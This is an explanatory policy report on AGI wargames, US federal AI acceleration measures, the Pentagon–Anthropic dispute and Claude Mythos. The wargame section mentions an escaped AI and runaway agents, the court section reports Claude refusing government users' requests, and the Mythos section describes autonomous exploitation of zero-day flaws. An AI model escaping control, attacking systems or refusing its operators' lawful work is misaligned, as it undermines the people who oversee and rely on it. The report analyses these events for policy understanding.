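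The leaders refuse to pause in October because their lead is too short, and refuse again in November because they are ahead. Critics see this weakness in Aschenbrenner's plan to use part of a lead for safety. The story makes the problem easy to imagine but does not show how likely it is. The writers chose the 6–4 vote, and to show a more hopeful outcome they wrote a second ending from roughly the same premises, in which OpenBrain slows down.

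### How far the patterns carry

The published results only partly support the common claim that players in these exercises race by default, think of safety too late, try to centralise control and rarely reach agreements.

Players readily choose acceleration, as Two Moonshots shows, though some resisted it. How late they turn to safety depends heavily on the script. In Robot Insurgency, the designers did not reveal until the second turn that an AI had escaped, so players could not have known earlier. The strongest example of centralisation, the Oversight Committee, is fictional. RAND's players mostly asked for milder measures: ways to work with AI companies, get information from them and shut down particular systems quickly. These exercises offer little support for Aschenbrenner's expectation that a frightened government would merge the companies, though a two-hour meeting may be too short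 for players to get that far.

The evidence on agreements is the most mixed. Players in *Intelligence Rising* do reach agreements but have difficulty keeping them. In *Robot Insurgency*, all four groups wanted to cooperate with China, but nobody played China, so the exercise didn't test whether China would agree.

Four groups is also a very small sample. If each group had only a 47 percent chance of wanting cooperation, all four would still want it about 5 percent of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). The corresponding figure is 61 percent for six runs, as in Two Moonshots, and 74 percent for ten, the number that Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) report in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, where 119 players faced a pandemic from an AI-made virus. Counting players instead of runs would exaggerate the evidence, because people in the same room influence each other. The calculation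 also treats the groups as random samples of decision-makers, which they were not. Only 17 of the 50 Robot Insurgency players were current or former American officials, and 11 of those were in a single run. The other 33 players were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

Players also expect AGI to matter because they know the game is about it. RAND invited many of them because they worked on AI policy or had shown an interest in it. A president may hear the same news between two other crises and doubt it. Real news also arrives more slowly and is less clear. In Robot Insurgency, the government establishes within a week that AI agents are to blame, whereas OpenAI took months to tell the public about its runaway agents in 2026.

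The organisers' own views could bias these exercises. The AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). RAND's donors for this work include Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, both long-time funders of AI risk research, though RAND says that donors have no influence on its findings. Bias can also be unintentional, because somebody has to decide whether a cyberattack succeeds or a treaty holds. One player of the Project's game wished that the results depended less on the game master's hurried rulings.

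Real decisions avoid some of these problems because the people making them have careers, money and lives at stake. In 2026 the US government had to respond to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability, and in June it forced the company to withdraw two models. The fictional European ministers had found it hard to act against a national champion. The US government's willingness to do so may mean that games exaggerate this difficulty, or only that it had less at stake in Anthropic than the ministers had in FlowGPT's developer. A single case cannot settle this, partly because a different president might have acted differently.

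Exercises can be run again with one thing changed. Smith and colleagues suggest giving future players a quick way to identify the attacker, which would show whether better information leads to better choices or to new disagreements. RAND's stated aim is preparation rather than prediction, so it matters less whether players behave exactly as presidents would. If several groups ask for a back channel to Beijing that does not exist, a government can set one up before it needs it.

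Exercises may also change the people who play them, as the title of Adler's account suggests, so an exercise with serving officials can affect the decisions it was meant to study. Governments have begun to take part directly. Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted a full-day exercise in the spring of 2025. The resulting report, *AI National Security Scenarios* from the Canadian think tank CIGI, urged governments to start assessing the most difficult scenarios immediately. In Washington, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026) has recommended that the United States run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI.

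## The federal acceleration programme of 2025 and 2026

Since January 2025 the Trump administration has relied on investment and looser energy regulation, much as the players did in RAND's Two Moonshots exercise, except that companies supply nearly all the capital. It has also tried to stop states from regulating AI, and it has a science programme that officials compare to the Manhattan Project.

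### The revocation of Biden's order

On 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on AI. Biden's order had required companies, under the Defense Production Act, to report any training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, along with the results of their safety tests. Three days later Trump issued his own order on AI dominance, which gave his staff 180 days to write an action plan.

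Repealing Biden's order required no spending and probably did little to speed up training, because the order had required companies to report their work but not to wait for approval. Trump's staff later wrote that it had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime", so they objected mainly to what might have followed. The clearest immediate effect was that companies no longer had to tell the government about their largest training runs.

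### Stargate

On 21 January the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle joined Trump at the White House to announce Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion over four years in data centres for OpenAI. That averages $125 billion a year, almost exactly what Berg and Ho calculated a national AI project would spend if it took the same share of the economy as the Manhattan Project did at its peak.

The money is private. Oracle owns the chips at one of the sites and OpenAI uses them, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*. Epoch AI expects that by late 2028 this site alone will have the computing power of 5.1 million H100 chips, about a fifth of what Berg and Ho thought a national project could pool by the end of 2027. Oracle is paying for its part of the work with new shares, bonds and credit from suppliers, and said in November 2026 that it had secured all the funding it needed (EconoTimes'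 *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract* (2026)).

Four months earlier, ServerNews' *Stargate* (2026) had said that the project faced serious risks and that its organisers still had to prove they could build what they had announced. Oracle's financing reduces that doubt by paying for construction, but Oracle's investors will get their money back only if OpenAI can keep paying for the computing.

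Stargate does more for frontier training than any other part of the programme, because it supplies compute to a leading developer. The government's contribution is harder to measure. Builders had started on the first site, in Abilene, Texas, before Trump took office, and he offered political backing and help with electricity. Private plans have kept growing since. In August 2026 OpenAI leased a 10-gigawatt campus from SB Energy, a SoftBank company (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). That exceeds the 7.4 gigawatts that Berg and Ho had thought would be enough for an Apollo-sized national project.

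### The AI Action Plan

The White House published its plan on 23 July 2025. The text, as reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), has three pillars:

- **Accelerate AI innovation:** Agencies look for rules to repeal, use more AI themselves, and encourage companies to release open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.
- **Build American AI infrastructure:** The government speeds up permits, offers federal land, expands the power supply and brings chip manufacturing back to the United States.
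- **Lead in international AI diplomacy and security:** The Commerce Department helps companies export complete packages of American chips, models and applications, so that allies do not come to depend on rivals.

The second pillar can speed up frontier training. Much of the first pillar is about using AI, because the White House thought the bottleneck was slow adoption, especially in large organisations, and "not necessarily the availability of models". Buchanan had made the same point with his example of the tank.

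The White House also acknowledged that the inner workings of frontier AI are "poorly understood". It recommended research on interpreting and controlling AI, arguing that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. On this view, research on control helps the country adopt AI faster. The plan does not address whether development should wait for the results.

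Two other recommendations were for the intelligence agencies to collect and share information on foreign frontier projects, and for the Pentagon to arrange priority access to companies' computing in a national emergency. The Pentagon arrangement is a much milder version of the "DX rating" that the U.S.-China Commission had wanted, because the companies would agree to it in advance and it would apply only in an emergency.

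The plan provided no money, since only Congress can appropriate federal funds. Agencies had to draw on existing programmes, and private investors had to pay for most of the construction.

### Permits, land and electricity

On the same day Trump signed an order to speed up federal permits for data centres. Under the plan, agencies can declare that a type of project normally has no significant effect on the environment, which spares developers a long review. They can also put more data centres into FAST-41, a scheme that coordinates federal permits for large projects and sets a timetable for them. The White House also wanted agencies to consider a single nationwide permit that would let companies build in wetlands and streams without giving notice first.

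Companies can also build data centres on federal land. By July 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency responsible for nuclear weapons, had chosen a contractor for an AI data centre and power project at its Savannah River site, according to the American Institute of Physics newsletter *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026). In such projects the public contributes land and officials' time, while companies usually pay for the buildings and chips. Faster permits help any data centre, whether its owner trains frontier models or runs existing ones for customers.

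The federal government controls only some of the approvals that AI data centres need. SpaceX plans to spend more than $74 billion on two AI campuses, in Arizona and Texas, but first it needs a county permit and a power contract in Arizona, and a tax vote in Starbase, the Texas town around its launch site. The public votes are due on 9 December 2026 (Sean (2026), in *SpaceX pledges $74B for two AI campuses*). Companies have noticed the opposition to such projects. Hale (2026), in *OpenAI wants to rebrand data centers as 'compute campuses'*, reported that OpenAI may start calling its data centres "compute campuses" to win people over.

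Many opponents fear higher electricity bills. Utilities often spread the cost of new power lines and plants over all their customers, and when demand grows faster than supply, prices can rise for everyone. In response, the administration recommended that Congress ensure new data centres do not raise household bills and make it easier for AI companies to generate their own power on site. These recommendations are in the legislative framework it sent to Congress in March 2026, reproduced in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026).

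On-site generation would avoid some of the cost of expanding the grid, but data centres that burn gas still compete with power stations for fuel and turbines. The proposed guarantee covers households but not small businesses. Keeping power plants from closing early, as the Action Plan calls for, preserves supply, but someone has to pay to keep unprofitable plants open.

### The attempt to override state laws

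In the Action Plan, the White House proposed withholding AI funds from states with "burdensome" AI regulations, but promised not to interfere with "prudent laws". Some Republicans in Congress wanted to go further, but on 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill.

Trump then acted without Congress. On 11 December he signed the order that *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan* lists as "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for AI". He told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold federal broadband money from some states. But a president cannot repeal state laws. Overriding them nationwide, which lawyers call pre-emption, requires an act of Congress, and the March framework called for one.

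Under the framework, states could still enforce general laws against fraud and harm to children, decide how they use AI themselves, and control where companies build data centres. States could not regulate AI development or penalise developers when other people use their models to break the law. By July 2026 Congress had not enacted the framework.

The administration argues that fifty "discordant" sets of state rules would hurt American competitiveness, and that AI development crosses state borders and affects foreign policy. This argument has some merit, because a model trained in one state reaches users in all of them, so a large state such as California can in effect set rules for the whole country.

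That is a good argument for a federal safety law, but the White House also asked Congress not to create a new federal body to regulate AI. Existing agencies would continue to oversee particular uses, such as medical devices, but none has general authority over training frontier models. If Congress banned states from regulating AI development, no federal agency would take over that power. The ban would probably end California's SB 53, for example, which makes the largest developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

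The administration says national-security agencies should have the expertise to understand frontier models and should consult developers about the dangers. This would give the government more information, but it would not let officials require developers to fix problems. Pre-release testing remained formally voluntary under a June 2026 order.

Pre-emption needs little public money. It is unlikely to speed up frontier training much at present, since publishing a safety plan costs very little compared with building a data centre. It could matter more if states tried to require licences or independent tests before a company could train or release a model.

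### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025, is the part of the programme that relies most on public money. It is meant to speed up science by combining the government's data, supercomputers and laboratories with AI. The Energy Department runs it through what the order calls the American Science and Security Platform. The intended process has four steps:

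1. The department collects scientific data from its 17 national laboratories and from other agencies, universities and companies.
2. Researchers use the data to train models for particular fields, such as biology or materials science.
3. AI agents use these models to propose hypotheses and test them in simulations.
4. Automated laboratories carry out experiments, and the results help to choose the next ones.

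The White House gave the department 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, 90 to identify computing resources, 120 to choose the first data and models, and 240 to review the robotic laboratories it could use. The department was to try to show the platform working on at least one challenge by day 270, which was 21 August 2026.

The department published 26 challenges in February 2026, and the list had grown to 33 by July (FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026)). The department showed the platform at a summit in Washington on 22 July. After several delays, the audience saw a pre-recorded video, which disappointed some attendees (FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026)). The department can say it met the deadline, but a video is weak evidence of how well the platform works.

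On the same day, the department chose its first 278 research projects from more than 5,000 applications, according to The Next Web's *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*. Universities lead 168 of them, national laboratories 87 and companies 19, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). The largest project will receive $60 million over three years to make nuclear plants faster to build and cheaper to run.

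#### Money and partners

In the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026), officials put the total federal commitment at more than $5 billion, from over 15 agencies. These are some of the main sums:

| Source | Amount | Purpose or form |
|---|---|---|
| Energy Department | Over $250 million by July 2026, $159 million more in October | Research awards |
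| Defense Department | Over $200 million for fiscal 2026, over $1.3 billion for 2027 | Interests include quantum technology and virtual models of physical systems |
| National Science Foundation | Over $400 million, plus $100 million | 20 test beds, and datasets that AI can use |
| NASA | Over $100 million in the next few years | Its administrator's estimate |
| Companies and other partners | Over $800 million by July 2026; industry total of $2.5 billion by November | Mostly computing, access to models and other help in kind |

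Much of the federal money still depends on Congress. Wilkinson (2026) reported in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* that Congress had not passed the 2027 budget for Genesis as of late November. Both chambers had rejected the White House's request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office. A Senate committee's draft allowed about $468 million for Genesis work across three other parts of the budget. Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs the mission, told Wilkinson that the mission was "limited by funding at the scale of the impact we ought to be having".

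*White House Orders AI for Science* lists Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI among the partners. The companies are giving less than it appears if they value their contributions at the prices customers pay, because they charge more for computing than it costs them to provide. Google's $40 million, for example, consists of credits for its own AI and cloud services. The credits are also marketing, because a laboratory that builds its work around one company's model may keep buying it. Taxpayers also subsidise the companies when the companies gain access to publicly funded scientific data.

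Scientists also worry that AI subsidies are taking money from other research. Gil has denied reports that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). But Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, expected total federal research funding to fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). If Genesis grows while the total shrinks, other research must lose money, even if no one moves funds directly.

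#### The comparison with the Manhattan Project

In the order, Trump called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The Energy Department and its national laboratories grew out of that project. Like the Manhattan Project, Genesis brings together scientists, industry and weapons laboratories, and some of its challenges concern nuclear weapons. AIP reported that Energy Secretary Chris Wright compared Genesis to both the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme.

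The Manhattan Project, however, had a single product, and the government controlled the work. Genesis has 33 challenges, including childhood cancer, the electricity grid and decades of data from space telescopes, and none of them is to build AGI or superintelligence. The AI companies keep control of their best models. Researchers choose a model through the platform's "Model Access Gateway" and can start using it without going through procurement. For frontier AI, then, the government is acting mainly as a customer. The $5 billion budget, about what Amazon planned to spend every nine days in 2026, is also far too small for the kind of project the U.S.-China Commission wanted.

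The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) uses "Super Intelligence" to refer to AI for designing enzymes, managing geothermal reservoirs and running particle accelerators. These uses are ambitious, but none of them requires superintelligence, which the official vocabulary makes easy to miss.

Genesis could still help frontier developers indirectly. Trump's order mentions AI development as well as its use, and one challenge is to design more efficient AI chips. Better chips would make future training runs cheaper, but new designs take years to reach a factory. Access to federal data might help sooner if companies may use it to improve their general models and not just the scientific ones. Trump left the department to write the rules on data use, model sharing and ownership.

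The safeguards in Trump's order cover classified information, cybersecurity, export controls and the vetting of users, but the order does not require anyone to test what the AI agents themselves might do. In a commentary, LawAI, which studies AI law, describes the order as a chance to modernise oversight of "dual-use" research, whose results could do harm as well as good. This matters most in biology, where the same models and automated laboratories could help to design a medicine or a dangerous virus.

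### How much faster

There seems to be no published estimate of how much the federal programme has sped up frontier AI. The companies were already increasing their spending before January 2025, and nobody can observe what they would have built without the government's help.

If the companies' total compute doubles every year and faster permits bring every new data centre online six months earlier, the companies would have about 40 percent more compute at any given time than they otherwise would (2^0.5 ≈ 1.41). This is an upper limit for a six-month saving on permits, because a developer that gets its permit early may still have to wait for chips, a grid connection or a local vote.

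The Energy Department aims to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade. That would take growth of about 7 percent a year (2^0.1 ≈ 1.07), but there is no agreed way to measure that growth. Counting papers, for example, would reward researchers for using AI to write more of them. In October 2026 the department announced an initiative in metascience, the study of how research works, to support the goal (Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Ushering in a Golden Age of American Science* (2026)).

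The most specific figures so far are for Aires Tide, an experimental flight vehicle that weapons scientists designed with AI and supercomputers and partly 3D-printed. They dropped it from 32,000 feet over Utah in two successful tests in May 2026. NNSA (2026) called it the first tangible demonstration of the Genesis platform and said developing it was seven times faster and 15 times cheaper than with traditional manufacturing. These are the agency's own figures for a single vehicle. 3D printing may account for much of the gain, since the comparison is with traditional manufacturing.

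## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy for bringing AI into the armed forces faster. In a subsection headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", he told officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. The clause lets the military use a company's models for anything legal, even if the company's own rules forbid it. Anthropic refused to give up two of its rules, and within two months the Pentagon had declared the company a risk to national security.

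### The two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. The Pentagon cleared the company for top-secret work after vetting it for 18 months, and in July 2025 the two signed an agreement worth up to $200 million. Neither side disputes this history, which Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California set out in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

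In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform, and officials told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions. Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its terms for the military were already looser than those for ordinary customers, and allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence.

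Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a different reason for each ban. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to fight autonomously, given how grave a mistake could be. On surveillance, he argued that AI changes what is possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". For instance, US agencies have bought people's location records from commercial brokers without a warrant. Officials could never read millions of these records themselves, but an AI system could use them to profile almost anyone.

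Both bans were only contract terms. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical way to enforce the bans.

### The deadline

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that the Pentagon's many other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would name it a supply-chain risk and shut it out of government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree.

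At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others that relied on it. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and told all companies that do business with the military to end "any commercial activity with Anthropic".

### What the Defense Production Act could compel

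The Defense Production Act lets the government issue priority orders, which a supplier must normally accept. The U.S.-China Commission had wanted such orders for its AGI project, and Hegseth would probably have used them to compel Anthropic to supply Claude. The Act also lets the government pay for production that the country needs and require companies to provide information, as Biden had required AI developers to do.

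The Pentagon would have had the strongest case for making Anthropic keep supplying the models it already sold, ahead of other customers. Making it drop the two bans in its usage policy would have been harder. The Commerce Department's rules let a supplier refuse a priority order if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale, and Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms. The Pentagon could have answered that Anthropic had already changed the policy for the military, so its terms weren't fixed. The administration could also try to rewrite the rules.

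The government would have found it hardest to defend a demand that Anthropic retrain Claude. A supplier may refuse an order for something it does not supply, and a model retrained to comply with requests it used to refuse is arguably a new product. Anthropic might also have argued that forced retraining was compelled speech, because the company regards Claude's training as an expression of its values.

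Even if the Pentagon had got a ban removed from the contract, Claude could still have refused some requests because of its training. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public-health agency, found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

No court has ruled on any of this, because by 27 February the administration had apparently dropped its threat to use the Act and chosen the designation instead, Lawfare reported. Lin pointed out that the two threats contradict each other, since Hegseth would have had to treat Anthropic as essential to national security to use the Act, but had to treat it as a danger for the designation.

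### The supply-chain designation

Hegseth used two laws. Congress passed the first in 2010 because it worried that hostile suppliers could plant malicious code in the Pentagon's systems. The law defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a national-security system. The secretary can exclude a supplier that poses this risk from contracts for such systems, but must first conclude in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, the Pentagon had never publicly designated any company under this law.

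The second law, from 2018, allows a similar exclusion. Its definition covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person", so the law is easier to apply to an American company than one about adversaries.

Neither law gives the secretary the power that Hegseth claimed in his post. Under his order, a bank that used Claude to answer customers' questions could not have sold services to the army. In court the government conceded that the order had no legal basis and described the designation much more narrowly. Contractors could still use Claude for other clients, and even to write software for a national-security system under an ordinary licence, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

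Most companies would have seen the post long before they read a legal brief. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with fears and doubts about the measures. Anthropic calculated that if all the measures took effect, it would lose between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and other clients with Pentagon ties, and several billion dollars of its total 2026 revenue.

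### The court rulings

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because each law sends challenges to a different one. Lin, in San Francisco, suspended the measures before her on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, heard the challenge under the 2018 law and ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September. That left the following position:

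| Measure | Effect | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order | All federal agencies stop using Anthropic's products | Lin barred agencies from carrying it out |
| Hegseth's order to contractors | Military suppliers end all business with Anthropic | Lin struck it down |
| Designation under the 2010 law | Anthropic cannot supply national-security systems | Lin struck it down |
| Designation under the 2018 law | The Pentagon and its contractors keep Claude out of the department's systems | The D.C. Circuit upheld it, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

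Lin found that a supplier who openly refuses a contract term is not a saboteur. She also doubted that the Pentagon had really feared sabotage. The Pentagon's case rested on a four-page memo written one business day after Hegseth had announced the designation. The regulations require a risk assessment from the department's intelligence chief, but the memo came from Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating with Anthropic, who later had a role on a White House AI task force. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael wrote to Amodei about the contract, "I think we are very close here".

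The Pentagon's account of the danger also changed. In March Michael warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off or alter it during an operation. After Anthropic gave evidence that it cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has installed it, the government argued instead that the company might "poison" a future version. Lin concluded that officials had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing it for criticising them in public.

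The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the start. In April it refused to suspend the designation, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military purchasing during a war (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In September it ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, found "ample support" for the view that Claude posed a risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked, and the two sides had disagreed over whether the contract allowed its use in an overseas operation then under way. The majority thought the Pentagon had acted because of the contract term, not Anthropic's opinions.

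Katsas also wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail (Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a company which is open about the limits it enforces does not pose a supply-chain risk in the legal sense (ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026)).

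The majority was right that a model which sometimes refuses orders is a real problem for an army, but an army can deal with it by buying a different model. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao had called AI "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*), which is true of every frontier model. The government had conceded to Lin that Claude was no riskier in this respect than its rivals. The case for singling out Anthropic therefore rests on its refusals, its contract terms and whether officials could trust it. Henderson seems right that an open refusal is very different from sabotage.

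In October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). The court had not decided by mid-November.

### The June memorandum

Trump signed NSPM-11, his memorandum on AI for national security, on 5 June, two days after the Pentagon reviewed and reaffirmed the designation. The memorandum covers both uses that Anthropic had tried to ban. The News International's *US plans to accelerate development and use of AI for national security* (2026) reports that Trump gave Hegseth 90 days to update the Pentagon's directives on autonomous weapons, so that the forces adopt AI systems that respect the military chain of command. A weapon could meet that condition by following its commander's orders even if no person approved each strike, so whether such approval is required depends largely on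 how Hegseth wrote the directives.

Trump also ruled out using AI to "conduct unlawful surveillance activities". This adds little to existing law and doesn't address Amodei's objection, which was about surveillance that is still legal because Congress has not considered what AI can do with the data.

Trump's science adviser Michael Kratsios said that the memorandum "ensures no entity can disable AI systems" and speeds up buying from several companies so that the government doesn't depend on one. Preventing companies from disabling AI systems would not have settled the dispute, since Anthropic had no means of disabling Claude and was asking only for two contract terms. Buying from several companies probably matters more, because each then has less power to insist on conditions. Later in June, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models under a different power, for which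 Lawfare sees at least a plausible legal basis.

### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's best argument is that decisions about military force should rest with a president, whom voters can remove, and not with the head of a software company, whom they can't. If every supplier could forbid some lawful missions, commanders would have to plan around each company's opinions. According to Michael's court declaration, Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for permission to make an exception. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but an officer under attack would see it as a veto.

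Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes a moderate version of the argument. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and refuse to sell to it, but objects to a company selling the military something essential and then keeping control over lawful uses of it. Even Lawfare, which argues that the designation is illegal, concedes that Claude raises some concerns about supplier reliability.

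Anthropic's defenders answer that "lawful" is a weak safeguard when the law is out of date. Congress may take years to write rules for AI surveillance, and an administration that wants to use AI this way has no reason to press for them. Until then, a developer's terms may be the only limit, and the developer knows best how its model fails. Defenders accept that the government may choose another supplier, but they argue that it should not use its power to make a developer remove safeguards that the law has yet to replace.

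Anthropic's ban on using Claude to choose whom to kill is easier to defend than its ban on surveillance. When Anthropic says Claude is too unreliable for that task, it is describing its own product, as an aircraft maker does when it states how much weight a wing can carry. Its objection to surveillance is mostly a political judgement, and a company has no special right to make it for the country. But officials are also badly placed to make it alone, because they would be setting the limits on their own power to watch the people who elect them. The decision therefore falls to Congress. The Cato Institute, which promotes limited government, says Congress should decide these questions, and *Trump's Anthropic Ban Is Lawless. Congress Must Respond with a Law* (Raul, 2026) calls for legislation. Raul signed a brief supporting Anthropic.

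The democratic argument justifies the Pentagon in refusing Anthropic's terms, but not in ordering other companies to stop dealing with Anthropic. Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose any supplier it likes, and Amodei had offered to help it move to another vendor.

### The government as a customer

The Pentagon's direct purchases gave it modest power over Anthropic. Their agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years, a small amount for a company that feared losing several billion dollars in a single year. The Pentagon had far more power over its contractors, who depended on military work and were ready to drop Claude to keep it. Lin's ruling took away most of that power, but a company that reads about the dispute may still decide against setting limits like Anthropic's. Trade associations for government contractors told Lin that their members feared similar treatment.

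Competition adds to the pressure. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer". Amodei called it "safety theater" in a leaked memo to staff, but he runs a rival company, so this is weak evidence about OpenAI's safeguards. Still, if one developer will sell without a limit, another that insists on it loses the contract, and the military still gets what it wanted.

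A large customer can also raise standards. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version of Claude before deploying it, and the 18 months of vetting were stricter than anything most private buyers could demand. Officials could also write limits into contracts, for example by requiring every vendor's system to wait for human approval before an attack. Such a rule would come from elected officials, as the Pentagon wants, and would not put a careful company at a disadvantage. Hegseth's January strategy also standardised contracts, but with fewer limits.

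The government's power as a buyer also depends on whether it can do without the product. In April, while Trump's ban was suspended, White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on Anthropic's new model, Claude Mythos, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using it. On 19 May, government lawyers defended the designation in court while the administration was working out how to use Mythos against cyber threats (Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026)).

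## Claude Mythos, the June 2026 order and the forced withdrawal of two models

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, less than six weeks after the Pentagon had declared the company a security risk. Because of the model's hacking ability, Anthropic did not put it on general sale. Instead, through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access to find and fix flaws in their own software. The White House then had to decide how to handle later models. By the end of June it had dropped one executive order, signed a nearly identical one, forced two Anthropic models out of use and asked OpenAI to hold back an OpenAI model.

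### What Mythos could do

The Washington think tank CSIS, in *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, describes a model that, without human guidance, found and exploited "zero-day" flaws, which the software's makers don't yet know about, in every major operating system and web browser. Britain's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, found that the model improved on earlier ones, with significant gains in multi-step simulated attacks. Mythos completed the whole attack in one simulation, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it.

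Sceptics suspected Anthropic of exaggerating Mythos's cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) tested that suspicion against the public evidence. An attacker has to find a weakness in a program and then write an exploit, the code that takes advantage of it, and the paper assessed these two skills separately.

The evidence for a jump in exploit capability is strong. Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks into one index and compared Mythos with the trend since early 2025. Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend (90 percent confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some early comparisons had rated the two models equal, partly because testers used a weaker, earlier version of Mythos and partly because both models already scored near the maximum on the older tests.

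The evidence on how well Mythos finds flaws is harder to interpret. In April, 21 large organisations recorded 142 percent more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline, and in May 262 percent more. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said frontier models had done a year's worth of testing in under three weeks. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in free use of Mythos, and older models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on them. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a widely used code library that other AI tools had already checked. Curl is among the most heavily checked software in the world, so there may have been little left to find. Epoch AI thinks the main practical gain was that Mythos raised fewer false alarms and judged better which flaws were serious.

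If many models can find flaws but the newest ones are much faster at exploiting them, defenders have less time to repair software between the discovery of a flaw and the first attack. Keeping Mythos from the public gives defenders a head start, but only until other developers catch up.

### The briefings and the shelved order

Officials learned about Mythos largely from Anthropic, including at the White House's April meeting with Amodei. In May the White House briefed AI companies, cloud providers, chip companies, cybersecurity firms and banks on a draft executive order, according to The Information. Trump later put the Treasury in charge of coordinating repairs to vulnerable software.

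The draft order asked developers to share their most capable models with the government up to 90 days before release. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR (2026). Trump was due to sign on 21 May, and the White House had already invited leading AI executives, but he called off the signing. He said he did not want to "get in the way" of the country's lead, according to *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026).

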